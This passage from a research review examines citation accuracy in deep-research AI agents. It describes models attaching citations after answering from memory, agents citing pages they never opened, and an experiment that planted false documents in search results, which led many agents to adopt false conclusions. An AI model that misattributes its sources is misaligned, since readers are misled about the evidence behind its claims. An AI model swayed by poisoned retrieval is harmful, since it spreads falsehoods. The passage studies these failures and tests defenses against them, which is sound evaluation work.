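If support and correctness were unrelated, we would expect 22.6 of the multiple-choice answers and 7 of the free-form ones to be both correct and supported. The actual numbers were 22 and 8.

This is weak evidence that support and correctness are unrelated in general. Only four multiple-choice answers were wrong, which left little room for a difference. Even if every wrong answer had been unsupported, 12 of the 16 unsupported answers would still have been correct. With so few free-form answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 57% and 42% about 70% of the time. Chauhan also notes that support seemed to predict correctness in an earlier version of the system.

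Withholding unsupported answers would cut multiple-choice accuracy from 0.902 to 0.537, because it would remove 15 correct answers and only one wrong one, and the scoring treats a blank as a wrong answer. Accuracy among the remaining answers would also fall, from 90% to 88%. On the free-form questions, withholding would remove five correct answers and seven wrong ones, which would raise accuracy among the remaining answers from 50% to 57%.

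An unsupported answer could have been correct for several reasons. A model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and it may remember the 2024 and 2025 papers from its training. One question concerned an equation missing from the extracted text. The system got it right, then wrong, then right again as its prompts changed, so it can't have been reading the equation.

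Some of the "unsupported" answers may also have had good evidence. The answering system could look at images of tables and figures, but the auditor saw only the extracted text.

#### An early test of ChatGPT

Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 160 questions about farming, such as which herbicides kill a particular weed. It gave 450 references, and 86% of them didn't exist. An agricultural scientist graded the answers and checked 50 references that the team could find. Converted from percentages where necessary, the results are:

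| What the reference did | Answer fully correct | Answer partly correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported ChatGPT's claims fully | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Supported them partly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gave no support | 7 | 18 | 14 |

Answers whose references gave no support were no worse than the rest. Of the references in the bottom row, which gave no support, 18% belonged to fully correct answers and 36% to wrong ones, compared with 13% and 49% of all 160 answers. Without that comparison, the low 18% could be mistaken for evidence that bad citations are a sign of bad answers. None of the five references that gave full support belonged to a fully correct answer.

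One of those five was a journal article with very good evidence on how phosphorus affects carbon in the soil. ChatGPT's answer didn't use this evidence or even discuss phosphorus.

Zuccon and colleagues conclude that support didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, but five fully supporting references are far too few to establish this. The table also counts references, not answers, and one answer can have several. These results are now mainly of historical interest because that version of ChatGPT wrote references from memory, whereas a deep research agent usually has a page to cite.

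#### Better citations than answers

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested a small model (3 billion parameters) on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require evidence from more than one document. The model answered 53.5% of them correctly. Its average citation score was 71.6%, based on how well the titles of the documents it cited matched those listed in the dataset.

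The study gives only the two totals, so the overlap between right answers and good citations can be estimated only within a wide range. If the citation score were the share of questions with good citations, between 25% and 54% of questions would have both a right answer and good citations. Between 0% and 28% would have a right answer with bad citations, and between 18% and 47% would have a wrong answer with good citations.

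Strict marking may explain part of the gap. A program compared each answer with the answer key after minor clean-up, so a right answer in different words could count as wrong. The citation score was more lenient in one respect, because it checked whether the model had cited the expected documents but not whether they supported what the model wrote.

Faizan and Alharthi also propose testing citation faithfulness by removing one document at a time and checking whether the answer or its citations change. With ten documents, this takes 11 runs per question, so they tried it only on selected examples. In one example, the citations passed the audit, but removing one cited document had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. A three-way table of truth, support and faithfulness would need this test on every question.

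#### Wrong papers in biomedical answers

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three AI models unsolved biomedical research questions and checked their citations. Fewer than 1% of the 4,863 citations were invented. Of 4,649 real citations, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim.

In one example, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but its link led to an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

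The 15.9% comes from a judge model that read only titles and abstracts. The rate was 10.6% with a second judge model. Using full texts made little difference, as the rate was 16.1% for a sample of 149 citations. In a preliminary check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer wrong papers than the judge models did, and medical experts have not yet validated the rate.

Jeong found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise grounded. The measure of grounding comes from a checklist for each question, which includes claims that the answer must back with real evidence, so both measures are about grounding. The result suggests that one wrong citation is a poor reason to assume the rest of an answer lacks evidence, though Jeong cautions that failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none.

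Jeong's results don't show whether claims with wrong citations are more likely to be false. The questions are unsolved, so they have no answer key. Individual claims, such as the one about the vaccine's effectiveness, could still be checked for truth, but Jeong didn't do this and doesn't say how many were true.

### Why support predicts truth in some tests and not others

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that unsupported claims scored lower for factuality. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chauhan's results, because the strength of the relationship between support and factuality depends on the questions, the sources and the checker.

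If a model learned the answer in training, it can be right whatever it cites, but it needs documents to answer obscure questions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of their questions correctly when it had to find evidence with the stronger search tool, and 93.5% when they gave it all the marked evidence. Missing support should therefore be a more serious warning about an obscure fact than about a well-known one.

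The reliability of the sources matters too. If an agent reads only accurate pages, every claim that a page fully supports is true. On subjects with many outdated or mistaken pages, more false claims will have a page that supports them.

Errors in the support check also make the relationship look weaker than it is. When b is 75, 100% of supported claims are true and only 20% of unsupported ones are. If a judge catches 60% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones, whether or not the claims are true, it would pass 77.5 claims on average, of which 69.5 are true, and flag 22.5, of which 10.5 are true. The shares that are true would then appear to be 90% and 47%, a much smaller difference than the real one. Errors in the truth check can have a similar effect, and even specialists made many of them in *DeepFact*.

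If the same judge gives both verdicts, the relationship between them can instead look stronger than it is, because a judge that finds a claim plausible may be more likely both to call it true and to accept its citation. Having different people or models give the two verdicts, without seeing each other's, reduces this risk.

Small samples add random error, especially for unsupported claims, which are usually fewer. If 20 of 25 unsupported claims are true, the margin of error on that 80% is about 16 percentage points. A joint table of 100 claims is therefore enough to tell 100% from 20%, but not to reliably tell 80% from 70%.

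## How true claims get wrong, missing or invented citations

A joint table counts the true claims that lack support, but it doesn't show why they lack it. Anyone who wants to keep those claims needs to know the cause, because a mistyped address needs a different fix from a fact the agent never looked up.

Suppose an agent made up of a searcher, a researcher and a writer has to report when the Vellan Dam opened and what it cost. If nothing goes wrong, the sources travel with the facts:

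1. The searcher finds a county archive's page that gives the opening year as 1962 and an engineering journal that gives the cost as £4.8 million. It passes on an extract from each, with the address.
2. The researcher writes a note: "The dam opened in 1962 [1] and cost £4.8 million [2]." Both addresses stand at the end of the note.
3. The writer puts the sentence into the report and copies both citations.

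The date can lose its source at several points and still be true:

| What goes wrong | What a checker finds |
|---|---|
| The searcher misses the archive's page. The writer remembers the date and links it to a tourist page about the dam. | A working link to a page about the dam that doesn't give the date |
| The researcher leaves [1] out of the note, and the writer copies the date from there. | A date with no citation |
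| The note has both citations, but the writer rewords the sentence and drops them. | A date with no citation |
| The writer merges the two facts and keeps only [2]. | A working link to a page about the dam that doesn't give the date |
| The writer retypes the archive's address and gets a word wrong. | A dead link |

The five causes produce only three symptoms. A missing citation may come from an error by the researcher or the writer. If the cited page is relevant but doesn't contain the date, the writer may have worked from memory or kept the wrong citation. To tell the causes apart, a checker needs the agent's log, which records what each step received and produced.

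### Facts from memory, with sources attached afterwards

Language models can often answer questions without searching. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested DeepSeek on 3,869 benchmark questions without search results, and 36.65% of its answers matched the answer key exactly. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was 18.58%. So a correct answer to one of these questions doesn't show whether a model used the search results it was given.

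Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew the distinction between a citation that supports a claim and one that the model relied on. They call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is among the documents the model retrieved.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*.

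A support check can show whether a cited document backs a claim, but not whether the model got the claim from that document. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model got the answer from the document. They call it post-rationalized if the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, though the reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases.

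To look for this behavior, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage among its documents.
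4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A model that cites an unrelated passage with a bare phrase added at the end is probably matching words, since the phrase isn't evidence for anything. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the answers in which the phrase appeared again, 63% to 70% of the total.

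Wallat and colleagues measured how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it. Ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases, so the paper's summary, which says that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, is easy to misread. The experiment also doesn't establish that the answers came from memory, because a model could take a fact from the right passage and then choose its citation by matching words. It does show that the citations of a leading 2024 model built for this task could depend on superficial wording. The researchers tested one model on one dataset and call for tests on more.

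### Later tests of what models rely on

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and three search agents that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. In one case, the base model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still among its documents.

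The control is needed because a model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. This can't happen with passages the model hadn't cited before, since removing the words restores the original input and the model's output is deterministic. It always happens with passages the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, if citations anywhere in the answer are counted. Counted that way, the planted rates were 79% to 90% but the control rate was 100%, so the high planted rates aren't evidence of post-rationalization. This doesn't invalidate the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported, because they looked for citations of the particular phrase, but they ran no such control.

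With previously uncited passages, the base model followed the planted words in about 13% of cases (145 of 1,123) on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 2.9% of cases on a fourth dataset, which contained web text. The two studies used different models, phrases and ways of counting, so the drop from 57% to 13% isn't evidence of progress.

None of the three agents trained for correct answers was detectably better than the base model on any dataset, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web text. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the reward never depended on which passage the agent cited. They also advise caution about the whole method, because once the words are in the passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

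Work on a model's internal activity also suggests that answering and citing are partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which values controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name such as "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the most decisive factors. Amplifying the parts of the model that promote citing restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers.

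These are small models, and all the experiments gave them the documents. The available evidence on newer agents that run their own searches is less direct. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, counted how many of the pages cited in their reports the agents had opened. On one benchmark, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 had opened 28% and Luna 5.6 19%, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had opened 2% and Opus 5.5 0.9%. In 45 of its 65 reports, Luna had opened none of the pages it cited.

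An agent can learn a fact from a page it hasn't opened, because search results include some of the page's text. Luna's search extracts had a median length of 585 characters, which is enough for a date or a price. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't see how much Sonnet and Opus had read. The low percentages show that a link in a report doesn't mean the agent read the whole page, but they don't show that these agents wrote from memory.

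Citations can also leave out sources that an agent relied on. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by moving through a network of linked records. When the researchers removed or masked records that an agent had visited but not cited, its accuracy fell in every setting.

### Systems that add sources after writing

Some systems are designed to add citations after drafting the text. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that drafts a paper, looks for passages with too few citations and searches for references to add. Its search script ranks candidate papers by citation count, which favors well-known papers over those that best support the sentence. *TinyScientist* (2025) requires its writer to cite every paper on a list of new papers, adding a suitable sentence for any paper that doesn't fit an existing one.

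Other designs add citations more carefully. In *Camyla* (2026), the writer leaves placeholders for references, and a citation agent finds candidates and compares each one's title and abstract with the surrounding text. A manual review found that fewer than 5% of the references the agent added were only tangentially related to the claim. Anthropic's research system also has a separate citation agent. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, it goes through the report and the documents after the research ends and decides where citations belong.

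A source found afterwards can still be a good one. If the archive's page gives 1962, a reader can confirm the dam's opening date from it, however the writer found the date. Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to check a claim directly. But as in a truth check, searching for a known answer favors pages that agree with it. This does little harm for a dam's opening date but a lot for a disputed medical finding.

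In a finished report, a checker can spot a fact the agent recalled from memory only when the cited page fails to support it. With the agent's log, the checker can search everything the agent retrieved for the fact. If the report gives an opening date of 1962 and that year appears nowhere in the retrieved material, the date probably came from memory. Fixing the citation then requires a new search for the opening date, since the agent has no better page to cite.

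### Wrong addresses

An agent can also read the right page but cite the wrong URL, as OpenAI's Operator did with a fellowship page in *Mind2Web 2*. The dead link for the price of Ansys may have had a similar cause, though we can't tell from the report alone. Such errors may explain some of the links that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counted as invented.

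Some wrong citations point to a different version of the right study. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that a study may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article, with different titles, authors and sometimes content. An agent can take a claim from one version and cite another. A checker who reads the cited version won't find the claim there, and may wrongly conclude that the agent made the claim up.

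The best fix is to stop the model from writing web addresses at all. Under the prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, the agent must cite the ID of a search extract, must never invent an ID, and may open only addresses that a search has returned. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes a memory that stores every search result and page under its own ID. Agents pass each other short summaries and IDs, and any agent can use an ID to retrieve the full text. If the IDs are unique across the whole system, they also prevent mix-ups between notes whose sources are numbered separately.

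IDs prevent an agent from inventing addresses, but it can still choose the ID of the wrong page. IDs can also end up in the report itself. MS-Agent, an open-source research system, labels its internal notes with markers such as "Note: 02e74b", and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* found some of these markers in MS-Agent's final reports in place of sources. Readers can't trace a claim from such a marker, but software could have replaced each one with the addresses stored in the note.

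### Testing one agent at a time

In the remaining routes, citations disappear when one agent hands its work to another. To find where this happens, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* tests each agent's output only against what that agent received. The test therefore doesn't count an error against a writer agent that copied it accurately from a researcher agent's note.

For each sentence *s* that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) goes through these steps:

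1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports *s*, and software confirms that the copied words are really there. If the passages together don't fully support *s*, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. It discards passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support *s*, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. It looks for the citations that belong to *s*. If there are none, the error is **uncited output**.
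4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with *s*. If these don't support *s*, the error is **insufficient citations**. Otherwise the sentence passes.

If the researcher's note about the dam cites [1] and [2] and the writer keeps only [2], the sentence fails at step 4. Step 4 can be too strict, because the sentence would fail even if both pages gave the date and the remaining link was enough.

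The study gives examples from AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system. One report stated that Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of their market price. The researcher's note had cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the final writer paraphrased the note and dropped the link (uncited output). Another report gave the average duration of central banks' investments and cited one World Bank document, although the writer had received the figures with a citation to a different one (insufficient citations). For a third report, the writer used an uncited note explaining how some neural networks show which data they focus on, and added a link to a journal article (uncited input reliance).

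To test the method, two annotators each labeled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The automatic labels matched the final human labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, so large differences between agents are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Where three systems lose their citations

The researchers ran three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For each task, they sampled up to ten sentences or extracts from each type of agent. Separately, they took the sentences in the final reports that failed an ordinary support check and traced each error to the agent that introduced it. The main agent, called the orchestrator, assembles the final report.

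| System | Agent | Sampled outputs with an error | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (writes the draft) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
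| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes each page separately and had an error rate of 0.9%, while AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the results of a search together and had an error rate of 62.0%. A searcher working from a single document can't confuse it with another source.

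AI-Q's orchestrator was more reliable than its researcher, yet it introduced 200 of the 236 errors (84.7%) that the study traced in the final reports. One reason is that every sentence in the report passes through the orchestrator, while much of what the researchers write never gets that far. Another is that the tracing method checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled the same sentence, the method counts the error against the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore good evidence that fixing the last step would help, but weaker evidence that the earlier steps are sound.

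Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's final-report errors overall. Of the orchestrator's 200 errors, 30% were hallucinations and 70% were citation errors. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% of errors involved citations. In contrast, 95% of TrajectoryKit's final-report errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

The researchers think the strength of the underlying model explains this contrast better than the arrangement of the agents does. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two systems use GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 as orchestrators. The researchers didn't test this by swapping models within a system.

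### Citation errors on claims that may be true

These labels don't show whether a claim is true, because the test compares an agent's sentence with the agent's inputs. The claims behind the 140 citation errors by AI-Q's orchestrator may or may not be true. If the researcher's note had the wrong year for the dam, and the orchestrator copied the year but dropped the link, the label would still be "uncited output".

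Some of the sentences labeled as hallucinations may be true. One sentence in an AI-Q report described a study of Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety. Nothing the orchestrator had received supported parts of the sentence, but the cited page does discuss some of those points. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned about them. An editor who deleted every sentence with this label could remove true and even well-supported claims.

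The study didn't check whether a sample of claims from each of the four groups was true. Such a check would show how many of the claims are worth keeping, and whether dropped citations really are a milder problem than hallucinations.

### Repairing the system and the report

The study tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes in the orchestrator's inputs with extracts from the cited pages. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

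| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra sentence in the prompt | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. This gain is promising but uncertain, because each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5 to 6 points, about as large as the gain. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because all versions answered the same 50 questions, but the study doesn't report it.

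The extra sentence in the prompt seems to have reduced uncited output, the error it targeted, which fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%. All citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so uncited input reliance and insufficient citations rose from a combined 22% to 47%. These are shares of a changing total, so some of the rise doesn't reflect more errors of these two kinds. The rise is also consistent with the orchestrator now attaching a link to nearly everything, but often the wrong one.

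A writer can also obey the new instruction by leaving out true facts that lack a citation. The steady RACE quality score is some evidence that the reports didn't lose much, but RACE doesn't check individual facts. Supplying extracts avoids this problem because it gives the writer a source for each fact.

Another option is to catch errors during writing. *DeepSurvey* (2026) assigns a set of papers to each section of a literature survey and checks the citations against that set after every paragraph. If the check fails, the system rewrites the paragraph using a record of the earlier mistakes.

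In a finished report, the easiest first step is to check an unsupported claim against the report's other sources, as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do with their grid of statements and sources. If the archive's page is in the reference list, the dam's date needs only a new link. If it isn't, a checker with the log can look for the date in the pages and extracts that the agent retrieved, then trace it through the notes to see which agent dropped the source. If the date isn't in the log, or there is no log, the checker has to do a new search. The claim should stay marked as unconfirmed until that search finds a page that gives the date.

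## How false claims get citations that support them

An agent can also make a false claim and cite a source that supports it, as when a report copies the local historian's wrong date for the Vellan Dam. Such a claim passes a support check, and a benchmark that treats cited pages as truthful, as *Mind2Web 2* does, will count it as correct.

### Four routes to a well-cited falsehood

A mistaken source is only one way for this to happen. The examples below are all invented.

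| Route | What the report states and cites | What is true | Truth check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | The dam opened in 1962, citing the historian | It opened in 1964 | A search that ignores the historian's page and any copies of it, and looks for official records |
| The source is outdated | The dam is the tallest in the region, citing a page from 2015 | A taller dam opened in 2021 | A search for the latest evidence available on the report's date |
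| The source gives one side of a dispute | The dam reduced the river's trout, citing a study that found a decline | Five longer studies found no decline | A search for evidence against the claim, or a specialist who knows the other studies |
| The conclusion doesn't follow | Floods halved in the decade after the dam opened, citing good sources for both facts, so the dam halved the flooding | The decade was dry, and floods also halved on a nearby river with no dam | A separate check of the conclusion, usually by a specialist who looks for other explanations |

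A strict support check could catch the bad conclusion about floods, because neither cited page attributes the change to the dam. But many evaluations never test such a sentence. *DEEPRUBRIC*, for instance, gives full marks to uncited reasoning steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* identifies reconciling sources and drawing logical conclusions from them as the main difficulty of deep research. Its score for consistency across sources might also miss the error, since the pages about the dam and the floods don't disagree.

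For disputed subjects, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues propose two measures that don't require a checker to decide who is right. They call an answer to a debate question one-sided if it lacks either supporting or opposing statements. A one-sided answer is also overconfident if it gets the top score, 5, for how confident it sounds. These measures would flag a report that gave only the study showing fewer trout, if the evaluator knew the question was disputed. But a report could easily avoid being flagged by adding one sentence about the other five studies, and still present the decline as the more likely result.

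### How often it happens in ordinary reports

The best available comparison gives only a loose answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, had research agents write articles on 100 subjects that recently gained a Wikipedia "Good Article", meaning one that has passed the site's quality review. They then looked for conflicts between the agents' statements and Wikipedia, and between the statements and their own cited pages. These are the results for five of the systems:

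| System | Conflicts with Wikipedia | Conflicts with the cited page | Supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 10.5% | 3.1% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 10.4% | 6.9% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 9.1% | 4.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 7.6% | 4.2% | 67.0% |

All nine systems for which both figures are available conflicted with Wikipedia more often than with their own sources, as we would expect if some of their errors came from those sources. Wang and colleagues suggest this explanation for LangChain with GPT-4.1, which has by far the widest gap between the two figures. But that system gave few citations, and its uncited statements couldn't count as conflicts with a cited source.

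LangChain with GPT-5 cited nearly everything, so its figures are more informative. Even so, all its statements that conflict with Wikipedia could be among the 32.4% that their cited pages don't support. If Wikipedia is right in each case, between 0% and 10.5% of its statements are false but supported. The totals for conflicting and unsupported statements can't narrow that range further, as with the small model in *ProvenAI*, which had better citations than answers.

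### Machine-written and low-quality pages

The quality of the pages that agents cite also indicates the risk. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of these as AI-generated.

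Copilot had the highest rate, 27.8%, followed by Gemini with 14.7%, Perplexity with 9.4% and ChatGPT with 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is based on 765 flagged pages out of the 10,453 it cited. That total includes pages the researchers couldn't read, so its rate among readable pages is probably higher.

The 16% is probably an underestimate too. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it failed to flag 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists identified as publishing AI-generated material. If all 105 articles were AI-generated and Pangram is equally accurate on other pages, the formula for correcting a judge's error rates gives 16 / 68.6, or about 23%.

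Machine-written pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged ones were. Some of those came from government websites and a medical research archive. But a machine-written page may contain a claim that a model made up, and another model can then cite the page as an outside source. The operators of one site with 28 flagged pages describe it as an AI-powered research tool and admit that accuracy is hard. Blocking a few such sites wouldn't help much, because 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites, and most sites with a flagged page had only one.

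Other studies suggest that agents do somewhat prefer better sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that the sites agents cited ranked higher on Tranco, a list of popular websites, than their search results overall. The study treats this rank as a sign of authority, but a popular site can be unreliable. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) used credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. Bing's results scored highest, and most AI search engines, though not ChatGPT or Gemini, scored between Bing and Google.

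In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 3,996 pages from 12 systems on eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the author's accountability. GPT-5 came first on six of them. Its sources averaged 4.55 out of 5 for neutrality, compared with 3.62 for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. A language model gave the scores after the researchers tuned its prompts on 45 pages graded by hand. Its freshness ratings differed from human ratings by 0.91 points on average, so they are a poor guide to whether a page is out of date. One of the researchers has ties to Gensee, whose search tool came third overall.

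These studies mostly cover chatbots and search tools, and a deep research agent that reads more pages may choose sources differently. None of them measures how often a poor page led to a false claim.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper can pass a support check because its text usually stays online after the journal withdraws it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five recent ones. For each article, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic and relevant papers, then asked it to summarize the article and say whether it had been retracted and why.

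In answer to the first two questions, Microsoft Copilot included 2 of the 15 articles without a warning, ChatGPT 5 included 3, Claude and Perplexity included 6 each, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, included 8. ChatGPT 5 did best over all five questions, but it answered all five correctly for only 8 articles. The three research tools in the main comparison didn't answer all five correctly for any article. The team collected the answers between June and September 2025 and marked vague warnings such as "controversial" as wrong.

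Deep research modes may be better at catching retractions. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the blogger aarontay turned the title of a retracted paper about mentorship into a question and put it to several AI tools. The deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity flagged the retraction, while SciSpace, Undermind and scite's assistant summarized the paper without mentioning it. The test was easy because the retraction had been widely reported, and it covered only one paper.

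A chatbot that avoids retracted work isn't always checking its sources carefully. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell articles to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek 1. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek may simply have failed to find most of the retracted articles.

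A retracted paper no longer counts as evidence, though some of its claims may still be true. A checker should find out whether any paper that an important claim depends on has been retracted and, if so, look for other support.

### One false document among the sources

Researchers have to plant a bad source to measure how agents respond to it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* did this with 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For each task, the researchers chose one conclusion and confirmed by hand that it was false. A language model then wrote documents presenting the conclusion as fact. The documents varied in style and in how reputable the publisher appeared, and they contained no hidden instructions to the agent. The researchers added them to the agents' private search results, not to the public web.

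Two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were each tested with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A judge model then decided whether each report endorsed the false conclusion or only mentioned, quoted or rejected it. On a sample of 300 reports, the judge agreed with human annotators 99.7% of the time.

No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. More documents made little difference, with averages of 59.5% for two, 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. The 54.7% is the rate when a convincing false document is available to the agent, and does not measure how often that happens on the open web.

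The researchers then changed one feature at a time, using up to three documents per task:

| What they changed | Average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Publisher's apparent authority | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Academic paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | Front 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, back 64.5% |
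| When the documents appeared | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

Whether a false document looked like a paper mattered more than whether it came from a prestigious publisher. Its search rank barely mattered, presumably because an agent can read a whole page of results, while a person might stop after the first few. When the agent found the document had the largest effect. An agent that finds it early may still come across evidence against it, but one that finds it just before writing has no searches left.

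Part of the difference between systems came from luck in searching. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in 94% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 80.9% of those, which gives 76% overall. WebThinker's figures were 72% and 76.4%, or 55% overall. WebThinker adopted the planted conclusions less often mostly because it found fewer of the documents.

Gemini Deep Research also adopted false conclusions, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. It was much more sensitive to a publisher's authority than the open systems were, with its rate falling from 54% for high-authority publishers to 8% for low-authority ones. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files, which an agent might treat differently from web pages.

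The study measures whether reports endorsed the false conclusions, but it doesn't show that they cited the false documents. The documents clearly caused the errors, since no report adopted the conclusions without them. But a report could have repeated a conclusion and cited a different link or none, so we can't tell how many of these false claims would have passed a support check.

### Two defenses

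The researchers tested two defenses on DeerFlow. One added an instruction to the user's question to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources confirmed it. The other used a second agent to search for evidence on the finished report's main claims and correct or remove the ones that failed this check.

| Defense | Adoption rates across the three models | Rate for Intern-S1-Pro |
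|---|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% | 76% |
| Instruction before research | 37% to 57% | 57% |
| Second agent afterwards | 20% to 58% | 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% | 62% |

Using both defenses worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but for Intern-S1-Pro it was slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same mixture of real and planted documents as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. A truth check that excludes the cited source and its copies would avoid this, although copies can be hard to recognize.

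### The same models could spot the documents

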